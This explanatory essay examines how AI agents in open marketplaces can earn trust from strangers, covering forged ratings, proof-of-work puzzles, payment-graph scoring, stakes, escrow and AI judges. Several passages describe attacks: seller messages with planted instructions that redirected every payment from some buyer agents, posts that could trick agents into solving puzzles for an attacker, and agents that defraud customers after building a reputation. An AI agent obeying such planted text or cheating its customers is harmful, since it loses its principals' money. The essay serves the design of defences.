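A shared funder does not always imply fraud. A company that automatically checks agents might honestly submit its results from 50 wallets. But its ratings would still be one opinion counted 50 times, and an average that treated them as independent would mislead buyers. The repeated scores and identical transaction sequences show that a few operators wrote a large share of the ratings, but the data are weaker evidence of how many reviewers were fake.

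### The designers' reply

ERC-8004's designers expected services outside the blockchain to rate reviewers and calculate more sophisticated scores than the raw average, which they never meant to be a trust score. According to Xiong and colleagues, the specification warns that unfiltered averages are open to Sybil attacks, and the registry's averaging function works only if the caller supplies a list of reviewers to include.

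Cheng and Friedman's result supports this approach. False identities can always exploit an average over all reviewers, because it is symmetric. If the average covers only reviewers on the buyer's own list, it is asymmetric, and a thousand new wallets cannot affect it unless the buyer adds one of them to the list. But a buyer who knows none of the reviewers has no list to supply, and such buyers most need a public registry. They could borrow a list from a service, but would then have to trust the service.

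Xiong and colleagues reply that the system for rating reviewers does not exist yet. One project, Helixa, ignores the raw average and calculates its own score for agents on Base, but this helps only buyers who use Helixa. Xiong and colleagues shared their findings with the standard's proposers and revised their paper in response to feedback.

They also recommend changing the standard so that each label has a fixed unit and range, and no single reviewer has too much influence on a score (one wallet on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times). Ratings should refer to a payment or task that others can verify, and changing a score should cost more when more money depends on it.

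The proposal to limit the combined influence of wallets with the same funder is harder to apply. If the limit covered wallets funded by exchanges, thousands of unconnected customers might have to share one reviewer's influence. If it exempted them, an attacker could fund each false reviewer with a separate withdrawal for little more than the withdrawal fees.

### Do agent buyers believe false claims?

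False ratings harm only the buyers who act on them, and Xiong and colleagues did not study whether anyone lost money. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) offers some indirect evidence. In this simulated market, customers' AI agents searched for businesses, negotiated with the businesses' agents and made payments. The researchers had some sellers try to manipulate the buyers' agents, for example with fake credentials, exaggerated claims of popularity or instructions planted in messages.

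The results depended heavily on the buyers' model. None of the tactics changed the choices of buyers running on Claude Sonnet 4. Fake credentials and claims of popularity won more payments from buyers running on two small open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b. Planted instructions diverted all payments to the dishonest sellers when buyers ran on GPT-4o or either of the small models.

All of these models are now out of date, and newer ones may be more sceptical. But scepticism about a seller's own claims may not protect a buyer from forged ratings, which seem to come from independent customers. A false score of 100 looks the same as an honest one, so even a very capable agent would have to investigate the wallets behind the scores to tell them apart. To test whether agents do this, researchers could forge some of the ratings in a registry, then give agents the registry and tools for tracing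 each reviewer's funds.

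## Can proof of work make an agent's signal credible?

Anyone can give an agent on Base a perfect score for a quarter of a cent, so the score is very weak evidence that the agent is any good. A more expensive act could be better evidence, but only if it costs less than an honest party gains from winning trust and more than a dishonest party gains.

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) works out this condition for employers who cannot tell able applicants from less able ones. In its main example, an able worker is worth 2 to the employer and a less able worker is worth 1. Education changes neither value, but *y* units of it cost the able worker *y*/2 and the less able worker *y*. The employer offers a wage of 2 to anyone with at least *r* units and a wage of 1 to everyone else.

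Reaching *r* therefore raises either worker's wage by 1. It costs the less able worker *r* and the able worker *r*/2, so only the able worker gains from reaching it when 1 < *r* < 2. At *r* = 1.5, the able worker pays 0.75 to gain 1, while the less able worker would have to pay 1.5. If education cost both the same, they would make the same choice and the employer could not use it to tell them apart.

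Signalling can also be wasteful. If half the applicants are able, an employer who cannot tell which ones would pay everyone 1.5. If *r* is 1.5, the able worker keeps 1.25 after paying for education and the less able worker gets 1, so both are worse off than if nobody signalled.

### A signal that language models made cheap

Writing a careful job application used to meet Spence's condition fairly well. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications for coding jobs on the online marketplace Freelancer.com before and after language models came into wide use. They had a model score each application from 0 to 18, mainly on how well it fitted the job post. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on an application got higher scores and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

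Employers valued these applications. A score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $25.67, when the average bid was about $149. In applications from late March 2024 onwards, the same increase in score was worth only $14.85.

In between, the marketplace introduced a tool that writes applications. Applications written with it scored 11.88 on average, compared with 5.16 for all applications before ChatGPT. Among the AI-written applications, those that took more time tended to score lower. Across all the later data, scores no longer predicted who would finish with five stars.

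To estimate the damage, Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which written applications carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The model was fitted to data from before ChatGPT, so these figures show the effect of losing the signal completely, which may be worse than what happened.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, measured the actual change on the same site. After the writing tool launched in April 2023, the correlation between how well a letter was tailored and whether the employer replied fell by 52%. It fell even for letters that workers wrote without the tool, presumably because employers could not tell which those were. But the study found no change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs over the next five months.

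Employers may have coped by using other evidence. The correlation between replies and workers' reputation scores on the site rose by 22%. Relying more on reputation favors established workers over newcomers, and reputation may not be a good substitute. In Galdin and Silbert's estimates, everything else an employer could observe about a worker, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

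Agents on Moltbook can write long, well-tailored posts with almost no effort, so such posts have never been a credible signal there, and karma is a poor substitute for one.

### How a hash puzzle works

A hash puzzle requires computation to send a message, however well the message is written. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, first presented in 1992, Dwork and Naor (1993) proposed that anyone sending an email should first compute a "pricing function". The function must be moderately hard to compute and easy to check, and computing a thousand answers must take about a thousand times as much work as computing one.

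One candidate for the proof of work was finding a square root modulo a large prime. For a 1,024-bit prime, this takes about a thousand multiplications, but anyone can check the answer with one.

Adam Back independently proposed a simpler scheme in 1997, which he described more fully in *Hashcash* (Back, 2002). It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string of bits that looks random. For email, it works roughly as follows:

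1. The sender writes down the recipient's address and the date.
2. The sender adds a number and hashes the whole text.
3. If the hash begins with *k* zeros, the puzzle is solved. If not, the sender changes the number and tries again.
4. The recipient hashes the text once, counts the zeros, and checks the address, the date and a list of solutions that senders have already used.

Each bit is equally likely to be a zero or a one, so solving the puzzle takes about 2*ᵏ* hashes on average, as *What is proof-of-work?* (2018) explains. Each extra zero required doubles the average work. About 5% of solvers need more than three times the average number of tries.

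The address and date stop a sender from using one solution for many recipients. But Back points out that an attacker could spend a year solving puzzles dated for the same day, then use all the solutions at once. Adding unpredictable information to each puzzle, such as that week's winning lottery numbers, would prevent most of this.

A hash puzzle costs an honest party and a cheat the same, so a single solution doesn't show which of them solved it. Puzzles can still separate the two when the cheat needs many more solutions. Suppose a solution costs $1 and a site requires one for each new identity. An honest operator who earns $5 with one identity makes a $4 profit. A spammer who needs a thousand identities that earn 1 cent each would spend $1,000 to earn $10. But the requirement wouldn't deter a fraudster who can steal $50 with a single identity, because that identity also costs only $1.

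### What would an identity cost?

The price depends on the hardware. Suppose that one processor core makes 10 million tries a second and rents for 2 cents an hour.

| Zeros required | Average time on one core | Cost of one identity | Cost of 1,000 identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 seconds | less than 0.0001 cents | 0.06 cents |
| 30 | 1 minute 47 seconds | 0.06 cents | 60 cents |
| 35 | 57 minutes | 1.9 cents | $19 |
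| 40 | 30.5 hours | 61 cents | $611 |

If a proof-of-work puzzle is short enough that a person would barely notice it, an attacker can solve it for almost nothing. Rating an agent on Base costs a quarter of a cent, and that fee has not kept the registry clean. A puzzle would need 32 zeros and take about seven minutes just to cost the same.

Making the puzzle harder also hurts honest newcomers. At 40 zeros, registering would take more than a day and cost nearly 70 cents, which is the median amount earned by agents on Base with traceable payments. An honest agent with those earnings would spend almost all of them on registering, while an attacker who expected to make $5 from a false identity would still pay to register.

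Assuming equal hardware is also generous to proof of work. If an attacker can hash at a hundredth of the cost, the 40-zero puzzle costs the attacker 0.6 cents, while the newcomer with a laptop still waits 30 hours. The signal is then cheaper for the attacker it should deter, the reverse of what Spence's condition requires. Back acknowledged that his scheme favours people with fast processors.

### Why puzzles did not stop spam

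The best-known calculation of how hard such a puzzle must be was made for email. In *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton (2004) estimated that a spammer's computer cost at most $1 a day to run, and assumed the spammer would want another $1 in profit. Spammers had once charged as much as 0.1 cents per message, a price Laurie and Clayton thought could return. At that price, 2,000 messages bring in $2, so to make spam unprofitable, the puzzle must limit each machine to 2,000 messages a day, or one every 43 seconds.

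The average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, not counting mailing lists. That is a thirty-third of the limit. However, spammers would buy fast machines, and even the fairest puzzles then available ran four times faster on the best computers than on the worst, which cuts the margin from a factor of 33 to about 8.

Spammers could also use other people's computers. If they controlled a million infected machines, keeping spam down to 1% of legitimate email would mean limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, or one every 346 seconds. That daily limit is only about four times what the average legitimate user's computer sent.

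Many honest users don't send email at the average rate. Laurie and Clayton examined one weekday's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. People tend to send email in bursts soon after switching on their computers, so the hourly versions of these limits would have obstructed 5% or 13% of legitimate users, depending on the limit.

The 43-second figure depends on the price of spam rising twentyfold. At the assumed current price of 0.005 cents, a 2.2-second puzzle would have been enough, leaving a more than 150-fold margin even after allowing for faster machines. The estimate for infected machines does not depend on the price of spam, so it is harder to dismiss. According to CircleID, Dwork later agreed that hijacked computers made the scheme unusable.

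Several replies tried to spare honest senders:

- Back objected that the calculation ignored schemes that charge only for introductions, meaning first messages to strangers. Dwork and Naor had already proposed letting people exempt their regular correspondents.
- Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, proposed charging only for messages that a filter suspects of being spam.
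- CircleID describes a scheme by Camp and Liu that combines puzzles with reputation. They observed that a computer that suddenly starts sending email is at least 95% likely to be sending spam, so a long record of normal use is informative.

In a mailing-list reply, *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, Laurie (2004) accepted that requiring proof of work for introductions might change the figures, but said that it would bring many complications. All three proposals need something other than the puzzle to distinguish good senders from bad ones. In a later mailing-list thread, *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*, one of the original pair says that this was their point all along.

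Requiring proof of work at registration is a kind of introduction fee, and it burdens attackers more, relative to honest operators, than it did for email. An honest operator may need only one identity, while a Sybil attacker needs dozens or hundreds. But an attacker does the work only once per identity and can then use that identity for thousands of ratings. Exempting established agents would also require a reputation score that attackers cannot forge, which open agent networks do not yet have.

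Computing power may also be easier to steal on Moltbook. Agents there can act on what they read in posts, so an attacker might use a post to get other people's agents to solve the puzzles, without infecting any machines.

### What happened with AI crawlers

Hash puzzles returned in 2025 as a defence against the crawlers that collect web pages for AI companies. The best-known system, Anubis, makes a visitor's browser solve one before showing the site, and it admits any scraper that solves the puzzle. *Block AI scrapers with Anubis*, by the system's developer, explains that the most common scrapers fail because they cannot run JavaScript, the language of the puzzle program.

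Anubis therefore worked early on mostly because scrapers could not run its program, however much their operators were willing to spend. In August 2025, according to the scraping company Scrappey, the code-hosting site Codeberg reported that many AI scrapers could now solve the puzzles. By then Anubis had kept most of them out of Codeberg for several months, which was useful to a site with a small budget.

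At the rates assumed above, solving a 20-zero puzzle for each of a million pages would cost 58 cents, which was never likely to stop a large company. The Wikipedia article *Anubis (software)* describes a similar argument by the security researcher Tavis Ormandy. He also showed that a crawler can solve the puzzles much faster with a purpose-written program than a visitor can with a browser. People with old phones wait longest and drain their batteries.

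Anubis's documentation recommends using proof of work alongside stronger methods, according to *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026). For other kinds of puzzle, *Clear Human Web* (2026) cites research that tested seven puzzle-solving services and six AI agents and found challenge-based defences broadly ineffective.

### Four things called proof of work

In proposals for agents, "proof of work" can refer to at least four kinds of evidence, not just hashing, and they prove different things.

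| Kind | What a stranger can check | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burned computation | A hash with enough zeros | Somebody spent roughly that much computation | Who spent it, and whether they are honest |
| Test of ability | A correct answer to a new problem | The agent had access to something that could solve it | Whether the same solver will do the real job |
| Useful computation | A result and evidence of how a machine produced it | The computation took place | Whether anyone else wanted it |
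| Record of finished tasks | A signed account of a job, its result and a verdict | The signers agree on what happened | Whether the signers are independent |

### Moltbook's maths puzzles

From 25 February 2026, agents had to solve a garbled maths puzzle, which tests ability, before their Moltbook posts became visible. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared the week before the change with the week after.

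| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 12,176 | 31,629 |
| Posts flagged as spam | 8.3% | 15.6% |
| Posts verified | 60.3% | 27.6% |
| Posts awaiting verification | 28.7% | 66.8% |
| Posts that failed | 10.9% | 5.6% |

Posts rose by 160% and the spam rate nearly doubled, so the number of spam posts rose from about 1,000 a day to 4,900. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the puzzles failed to reduce spam. But the same update also loosened the advice on following other agents. The researchers suggest that this gave marginal posts a larger audience, which may have encouraged more of them.

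The verification figures allow a more favorable reading of the change. Multiplying the shares by the daily totals gives about 7,300 verified posts a day before the change and 8,700 after it, a rise of only 19%. Posts awaiting verification rose from about 3,500 to 21,100 a day, which accounts for 91% of the total increase. If Moltbook did hide unverified posts, most of the additional posts never reached readers.

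That would fit with a return of token minting, since cryptocurrency's share of posts in the general community jumped in the same week. A simple minting script cannot read a garbled maths problem, but it may not need to if the program that credits the tokens can read unverified posts. That program may have been able to, since Zerhoudi and colleagues' crawler could collect them.

The comparison is also flawed because posts were already failing verification before 25 February, so some kind of check was probably running before the archived instruction file mentions it. It is unclear how many of the posts awaiting verification later passed. The dataset is public, so a researcher could compare the spam rate among verified posts alone, which would be a much better test of whether the puzzles kept spam away from readers.

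Even a puzzle that stopped every script would not show which agents to trust. An agent running a scam can solve it as easily as one giving honest advice, because both may well be the same model with different instructions. Solving puzzles also costs very little. If a small model costs 10 cents per million tokens and each solution takes 500 tokens, a thousand solutions cost 5 cents.

Moltbook's puzzle can at best show that a language model was involved. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) has the same goal for the web in general, and such a test could help a site exclude simple scripts. But a script's author can add a call to a model, just as scrapers began solving Anubis's puzzles.

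Harder problems would not necessarily help. *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (2025) proposes slowing down web agents with puzzles that require reasoning. Solving them takes more model output, which makes each visit more expensive, much as requiring extra zeros in a hash does, but the price is still the same for honest and dishonest visitors.

A difficult test can help show whether an agent is competent. For example, an agent that claims to be good at debugging could fix a new bug while the customer watches. A weak agent would find this harder than a strong one, as Spence's condition requires. But the operator could use an expensive model for the test and a cheap one for the paid work. Even a skilled agent may also be dishonest.

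### Work that somebody wants

Dwork and Naor noted that solving their puzzles served no purpose except deterrence, and hoped someone would find a way to make the computation useful. This looks more promising with AI agents, because many people want computation done. An agent might earn trust by translating documents or running simulations that customers have paid for.

Demirel (2026), in *Proof of Demand Is Not Proof of Work*, identifies three properties that a receipt for such work might have:

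- **Work soundness:** the machine really did the computation.
- **Job binding:** the computation was for the particular job named on the receipt.
- **Demand exogeneity:** the order came from an outsider, not from someone working with the party that did the job.

A receipt can have the first two properties without the third. Suppose an operator controls two wallets and uses the first to pay the second $10 for a translation, which the operator then produces. The work is real and matches the order, but the operator still has the $10. After a thousand such orders, the second wallet has a record of $10,000 in sales, and the operator has paid only for the translations and the transaction fees.

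Payments within a coalition, however large, therefore add nothing to the cost of faking demand. Demirel also proves that when new identities are free, a coalition can imitate the receipts of independent customers, so nobody can tell from the receipts alone whether outsiders wanted the work. The few ERC-8004 ratings that cite a payment have this weakness, because the seller may control the payer.

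Useful work can be cheaper to fake than useless work. If a computation costs $1 and the operator can sell the result for 80 cents, the fake order costs only 20 cents, whereas a spent hash can't be resold. Demirel finds that this resale value may weaken security, strengthen it or make no difference, depending on who can sell the results and how much demand there is.

Demirel proposes an unrecoverable tax on every payment. If 2% of each payment were destroyed, $10,000 in false sales would cost the operator $200, though the tax would not reveal whether a customer is independent. Honest customers would also have to pay it, so, like any other fee, it must be low enough for them and high enough to deter a coalition.

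Demirel focuses mainly on blockchains that would use this kind of work to help decide who adds the next block, and the failure predicted for them is still theoretical. The argument about payments is simpler and applies to any system that treats an agent's sales as evidence of its quality.

### Records of finished tasks

A record of finished tasks is closest to what people usually mean by a track record. ANP2 Network argues for such records in *Reputation You Can Mint for Free Is Not Reputation*, which makes the case for its own agent protocol. The protocol requires a hash puzzle for each new identity and bases reputation on signed records of tasks that an independent party has checked. The checker must not be the customer, the worker or anyone else who profits from the verdict.

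ANP2 is right that such a record is more informative than an upvote, since it describes an event that others can investigate. But it goes too far in arguing that the scoring formula doesn't matter if ratings are free to produce. Maximum-flow scoring limits how high false identities can score even when they are free to create.

The puzzle also does little to protect the records. A dishonest operator needs three identities to play the customer, the worker and the checker. A 40-zero puzzle costs 61 cents, so all three cost $1.83. The operator can reuse them for every task, so after a thousand invented tasks they have cost less than a fifth of a cent per record. ANP2's rule about independent checkers would exclude these records, but only if the network discovers that the three identities belong to one person.

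A buyer doesn't have to rely on the checker if they can easily check the result themselves. Anyone can run a program on new test cases, for example, or use a computer to check a formal proof. This works well only if the check measures the right thing. In Vaid's experiments, where the tests were faulty, a record of accepted submissions would have favoured the cheats.

Even an accurate record is better evidence of ability than of future honesty. An agent that has completed a hundred small jobs was presumably paid for them, so building the record may have cost it nothing. If a dishonest agent can do the same jobs, it can build the same record and then cheat on the first large order. Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on how much future business, or money it had put at risk, the agent would lose.

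## What other evidence can an agent offer a stranger?

A long list of sales proves little if the operator could have made the purchases itself. The list is better evidence when some of the customers also buy from businesses the stranger already uses, because a fake customer would have to spend real money at those businesses to look genuine. *Anduin* (2026), by Ramji, Zeng and colleagues at Circle, the company behind the digital dollar USDC, turns this idea into a rating system. The system uses only the public record of x402 payments and needs no reviews, deposits or puzzles.

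### Following the money

Anduin treats payments as a graph, with buyers on one side and providers (the services they pay for) on the other. A line joins a buyer to a provider if the buyer has paid that provider recently, and the line's width is the amount paid. To rate unfamiliar providers for a particular buyer, Anduin does the following:

1. It finds the providers that the buyer already pays, called known providers.
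2. It finds the other customers of those known providers.
3. It follows those customers to the providers that they pay but the buyer does not. These are the candidates.
4. For each candidate, it calculates how much could flow from the buyer along these routes if every line were a pipe no wider than the payments it represents.

The last step is the maximum-flow calculation that limits what false identities can gain in a reputation network. Ratings depend on the buyer, so the same provider can score highly for one buyer and have no score for another.

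Ramji and colleagues compare three versions of the calculation with a small example. A buyer has paid $4 to a known provider, P. Two other customers, here called Lee and Mia, have paid both P and a candidate, Q. Lee paid each of them $8, and Mia paid each of them $1.

- **Plain maximum flow** gives Q a rating of 4. Lee's and Mia's pipes could carry 9 between them, but everything must first pass through the buyer's $4 pipe.
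- **The sum rule** treats each customer separately, as if each had the buyer's $4 pipe to itself. Lee's route carries 4 and Mia's carries 1, so Q scores 5.
- **The amplified rule** multiplies the width of the buyer's pipe by the number of customers who have paid both P and Q. With two such customers, the pipe carries 8, all of which can go through Lee, so Q scores 8.

Plain maximum flow often gives candidates tied scores, as it did for 78% of the buyers in the study. The other two rules produce more varied scores because they give a candidate extra credit when several customers have chosen it.

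### Why a fake customer must spend real money

Suppose an attacker wants a high rating for its own provider, which no honest customer has ever paid. Every route to that provider runs from the buyer to a known provider, then to another customer, and then to the attacker's provider. The other customer on each route must therefore be fake.

The pipe between a known provider and a fake customer is as wide as the amount the fake customer paid there. The attacker loses that money, because it doesn't own the known provider. If all the fake customers together have paid known providers $50, these pipes carry at most 50, so the attacker's rating can't exceed 50. Adding identities doesn't help, because a thousand fake customers who pay 5 cents each still pay only $50 in total. Larger payments from the fake customers to the attacker's own provider don't help either, because they widen only the last pipe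 on each route.

The sum and amplified rules have the same limit. They let more flow leave the buyer, but they do not increase the capacity of the links between known providers and fake customers.

However, the attacker receives the services it bought from the known providers for $50. If it needed those services anyway or can resell them, the attack costs less than the proof implies. The proof also covers only providers without genuine customers, so it does not apply to an agent that has served people honestly and then decides to cheat.

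### How well the ratings work

Ramji and colleagues collected 66.1 million x402 payments made on 16 blockchains between 23 March and 26 August 2026. The payments totaled $6.1 million, and the median was one cent. The researchers calculated ratings from the 90 days before 21 June, then checked which new provider each buyer paid first in the next 30 days. Only 813 of 136,646 buyers paid a new provider that already had at least two customers, so the test covers a small and unusually active group.

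These buyers had an average of 381 candidates each. The table shows how often each rule ranked the buyer's actual choice first. It also shows what an attacker would have to spend to put its own provider first, or in the top ten, for all 813 buyers.

| Rule | Actual choice ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-ten place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $848 |
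| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $100 |
| Plain maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $1,701 |
| Sum rule | 20.0% | $4,330 | $961 |
| Amplified rule | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,145 |

Collaborative filtering is the method behind "customers who bought this also bought". Here, it counts the customers that a candidate shares with the buyer's known providers, however little they spent. It predicts choices about as well as the amplified rule, which reached 23.6% with a different way of weighting payments, but Anduin's ratings cost 23 times as much to manipulate. That falls to about 11 times as much when an agent picks from the top ten instead of always taking the first.

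### Where the protection is thin

The 813 buyers spent $41,331 in 90 days, so $8,259 is 20% of their spending. But Anduin protects large buyers least in proportion to their spending, although they are the most profitable to deceive. The largest buyer spent $12,612, and an attacker could capture first place in its ranking for $291, about what that buyer spends in two days. The 734 smallest buyers spent $3,765 in total, and adding them to an attack on the other 79 raises its cost by $2,769.

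Anduin also assumes that the buyer's known providers are honest. Suppose an attacker runs a useful service and the buyer has paid it $1. A fake customer can pay $1 to this service and $1 to the attacker's new provider, and both payments return to the attacker. Under the sum rule, a hundred such customers would add 100 to the new provider's rating for $3.40 in fees, at the average of 1.7 cents per payment. Plain maximum flow would limit the gain from this route to $1.

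Ratings based on payments don't help newcomers. A buyer that has never paid anyone has no known providers to start from, and a provider has no rating until a customer connected to the buyer has paid it. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers begin with a list of approved providers, which somebody has to draw up.

Finally, the test measures whether Anduin predicts what buyers choose, not whether they were satisfied. About half of buyer-provider pairs had only one payment between them. For these pairs, the payment record looks the same whether the buyer needed the service only once or received nothing for their money.

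### Limiting what a buyer can lose

A buyer that can't tell which providers are honest can still limit how much it pays them. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a system that decides whether a payment may go through. The system keeps a graph of how much money each agent trusts another with. A buyer can pay an unfamiliar provider only if the paths of trust between them have enough spare capacity for the whole amount.

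The payment reserves that capacity, so no other payment can use it at the same time. What happens next depends on the buyer's feedback:

- Positive feedback releases the capacity and adds a direct link from buyer to provider, equal to the payment.
- Neutral feedback, or none before the deadline, releases the capacity and adds nothing.
- Negative feedback destroys the reserved capacity permanently. The buyer does not get the money back.

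If honest agents extend $20 of trust to a group of false identities, honest buyers can have at most $20 at risk with the whole group at any moment. Zhang and colleagues tested this with up to 10,000 false identities, and the limit held. A new provider can buy its first trust from one of several agents that the system's founders chose as trustworthy. It pays a non-refundable fee equal to the trust it receives, so an attacker must first pay $10 to put another $10 of buyers' money at risk this way.

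The limit caps losses at any one moment but not over time. If a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the deadline, the capacity comes back and the provider can use it to cheat again. Dishonest buyers can also reserve capacity, withhold feedback until the deadline and then reserve it again, which may prevent honest buyers from paying anyone.

AgentValve would also refuse many honest payments today. On a network of 1,055 agents built from real Ethereum transfers, it approved only 50 of 100 sample payments, even with its most generous search settings. In denser simulated networks, it approved nearly all payments. Approving a simple payment costs roughly 4 to 21 cents on Ethereum, far too much for a typical x402 purchase of one cent.

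### The patient cheat

An agent might complete a hundred $10 jobs at a profit of $1 each and expect another $200 in profit from future business. A new customer then offers $1,000 in advance for a large job that would earn an honest agent $100 in profit. If the agent keeps the money and does nothing, it makes $900 more than it would by doing the job, but loses the $200 in future profit. It is $700 better off and can start again under a new name.

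Anduin would not prevent this, because the agent earned its rating from real customers. The $1,000 payment could even improve its rating for other buyers, since Anduin counts payments rather than results.

AgentValve does better if the hundred jobs were for different customers. Each customer extends $10 of trust to the agent, and a payment can use at most eight paths at the largest setting tested. If the agent bought its first $10 of trust on entry, a new customer could send it no more than $80 in one payment. But if all the jobs were for the same customer, that customer would extend $1,000 of trust, and the agent could take the full amount.

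*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. It proposes stricter limits for less trusted agents, including caps on transaction value. A cap would force a dishonest agent to work its way up through larger jobs, though these could be profitable too.

It is tempting to assume that an agent with more reputation always has more to lose. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, show why this can be wrong. In their model, reputation determines how much money customers entrust to an agent in each period. An honest agent keeps a share *f* of it as a fee, while a cheat takes a larger share *θ* once and then starts again with little reputation. A dollar in the next period is worth *β* dollars now. If reputation changes slowly, temptation grows with reputation when:

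*θ* > *f*/(1 − *β*)

The right-hand side is the present value of all future honest fees per dollar handled in each period. In some of the simulations, *f* is 0.06, *θ* is 0.7 and *β* is 0.9, so the right-hand side is 0.6 and the condition holds. An agent that handles $1,000 per period could earn honest fees with a present value of $600 or steal $700. For an agent that handles $10,000, the amounts are $6,000 and $7,000. A $500 cost of starting again would deter the smaller agent but not the larger one. This comparison leaves out what a cheat can earn after starting again, which would make cheating more attractive.

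If *β* rises to 0.95, the right-hand side becomes 1.2 and a better reputation strengthens the incentive to be honest. In the model, *β* is closer to 1 when customers arrive more often. Reputation should therefore work better for an agent with a steady stream of small orders than for one that waits months between orders.

### Stake

A stake gives a cheating agent something else to lose. In the example of the $1,000 job, cheating leaves the agent $700 better off, so a stake of just over $700 would deter it if cheating always meant losing the stake. If the agent would lose its stake only half the time, the stake must exceed $1,400, which is more than the job is worth. An honest agent would have to lock up the same amount to earn $100, and many small operators could not afford to.

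Gatta and colleagues model how this cost affects honest agents. If the agent that handles $10,000 per period must stake 20% of that, or $2,000, stealing $7,000 nets it only $5,000. If locking up the stake costs 3% per period, the agent's honest income falls from $600 to $540 per period, which is worth $5,400 in total. Honesty becomes the better choice, but the honest agent gives up a tenth of its income. Gatta and colleagues also prove that a larger stake never leads an honest agent to put more effort into quality and may lead it to put in less, because extra business is worth less to it.

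*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could stake computing time or credits for running a model, rather than cash, and lose them if they break a contract. This might suit agents that already hold such credits, though they could not use the credits while they were staked.

Somebody must still decide when an agent has misbehaved. If the customer decides, it can demand a discount by threatening to report good work as bad. If the agent's operator decides, the stake does not deter cheating. The model assumes that a cheat always loses its stake, so it does not address this problem.

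### Vouching

An agent with no money or history might find another agent to vouch for it. Vouching is credible only if the agent that vouches can lose something. *Traxia* (2026) proposes a system for scientific publishing by AI agents in which an agent can stake its reputation on another's paper. The agent that vouches loses reputation if the paper is later retracted and gains some if others can reproduce the results. Its gain or loss therefore depends on the people or agents who decide on retractions and repeat the experiments.

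Vouching works badly if the voucher's reputation is easy to replace. It can also fail when vouchers risk real money, because a cheat can compensate them. If three vouchers each put up $100 for the agent with the $1,000 job, the agent can repay all three and still come out $400 ahead. To prevent this, their combined stake would have to exceed $700, as would a stake from the agent itself. Honest vouchers would also want a fee for taking this risk, and they would probably charge strangers the most.

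A patient cheat can also build a good record by vouching for other agents or informing on them, and then sell it. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) calls a version of this "reputation laundering", in which an agent mixes valid reports about others with false ones. In one of the paper's mechanisms, an agent starts with a reliability score of 2/3, as if it had already made three reports and two were valid. After eight valid reports and two false ones, its score is 10/13, or 0.77, which is higher than the score of a newcomer that has never lied.

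Counting each false report three times would lower this agent's score to about 0.57 in the long run. But the system can only count false reports that somebody has checked, and checking costs money.

### Escrow and its judges

With escrow, a third party or a program holds the customer's money until the work is done. Escrow matters more for agents than for people because, according to *RAILS* (2026), agents dealing with each other have no chargebacks or consumer-protection scheme. ERC-8183, a draft Ethereum standard from February 2026, describes one form of escrow. The customer deposits the payment, the provider submits its work, and an evaluator approves or rejects it. If the evaluator doesn't respond before the deadline, the customer can take the money back.

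Escrow removes most of the advantage of being patient. The agent with the $1,000 job gets nothing until the evaluator approves the work, however good its record, so its best option is to influence the evaluator. A survey of security in agent commerce by Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describes four ways to do this: bribing the evaluator, filling the pool of evaluators with false identities, secretly running both the provider and the evaluator, and interfering with the transaction that assigns an evaluator.

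ERC-8183 lets the customer choose the evaluator and does not require the evaluator to put up a stake. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement in *SoK* with a series of jobs. The task was to calculate a document's digital fingerprint, which has only one correct answer. When payment needed only the evaluator's approval, the escrow paid for all 12 faulty submissions and only 8 of 16 correct ones. An automatic check of the answer stopped all payments for faulty work, but half the correct work still went unpaid because the evaluator could refuse to run the check. When providers could run the check themselves, the escrow paid for all 16 correct submissions.

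Few jobs have a single correct answer, so Sun and colleagues also tested AI models as judges. Fourteen models evaluated 120 answers that people had already scored for helpfulness. By the researchers' standard, 48 deserved approval and 72 did not. Qwen3.6 Plus, one of the stricter judges, approved 16 of the 72 weak answers and did not approve 25 of the 48 good ones. Such a judge would protect customers from most weak work but would often deny honest providers approval for good work.

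Adding more judges did not solve the problem. Among the smaller models in the study, majority votes by seven judges approved about as many weak answers as single judges did, typically 44 or 45 of the 72. One reason is that most of these models were lenient individually, but judges can also share the same mistakes. If the correlation between any two judges' errors is *ρ*, then *n* judges provide about as much information as this many independent ones:

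*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, nine judges are worth only 1.8 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than two. Copies of the same model could easily have errors this correlated.

Evaluators could also put up stakes to discourage bribery. Sun and colleagues show that if a fraud gains *g*, needs *t* false approvals, and each false approval has a probability *q* of costing the evaluator its stake, then each stake must exceed *g*/(*tq*). In the $1,000 job example, cheating gains $900, so with three approvals required and a 50% chance of punishment, each evaluator would have to risk more than $600. For subjective work, it may be impossible to prove that an approval was dishonest, in which case *q* is zero and no stake is large enough.

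Escrow is also expensive for small purchases. Ramji and colleagues give $1 as an example of a minimum for such services, a hundred times the median x402 payment.

### Independent validation

A stranger can check some work without relying on anyone's opinion. According to Xiong and colleagues, ERC-8004's validation registry is meant to support several methods. Another party can repeat the computation, forfeiting a stake if it lies about the result. A provider can supply a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced the output, or run the model on special hardware that certifies which program it is running. Sun and colleagues discuss another option, which is to accept a result unless someone successfully challenges it before a deadline.

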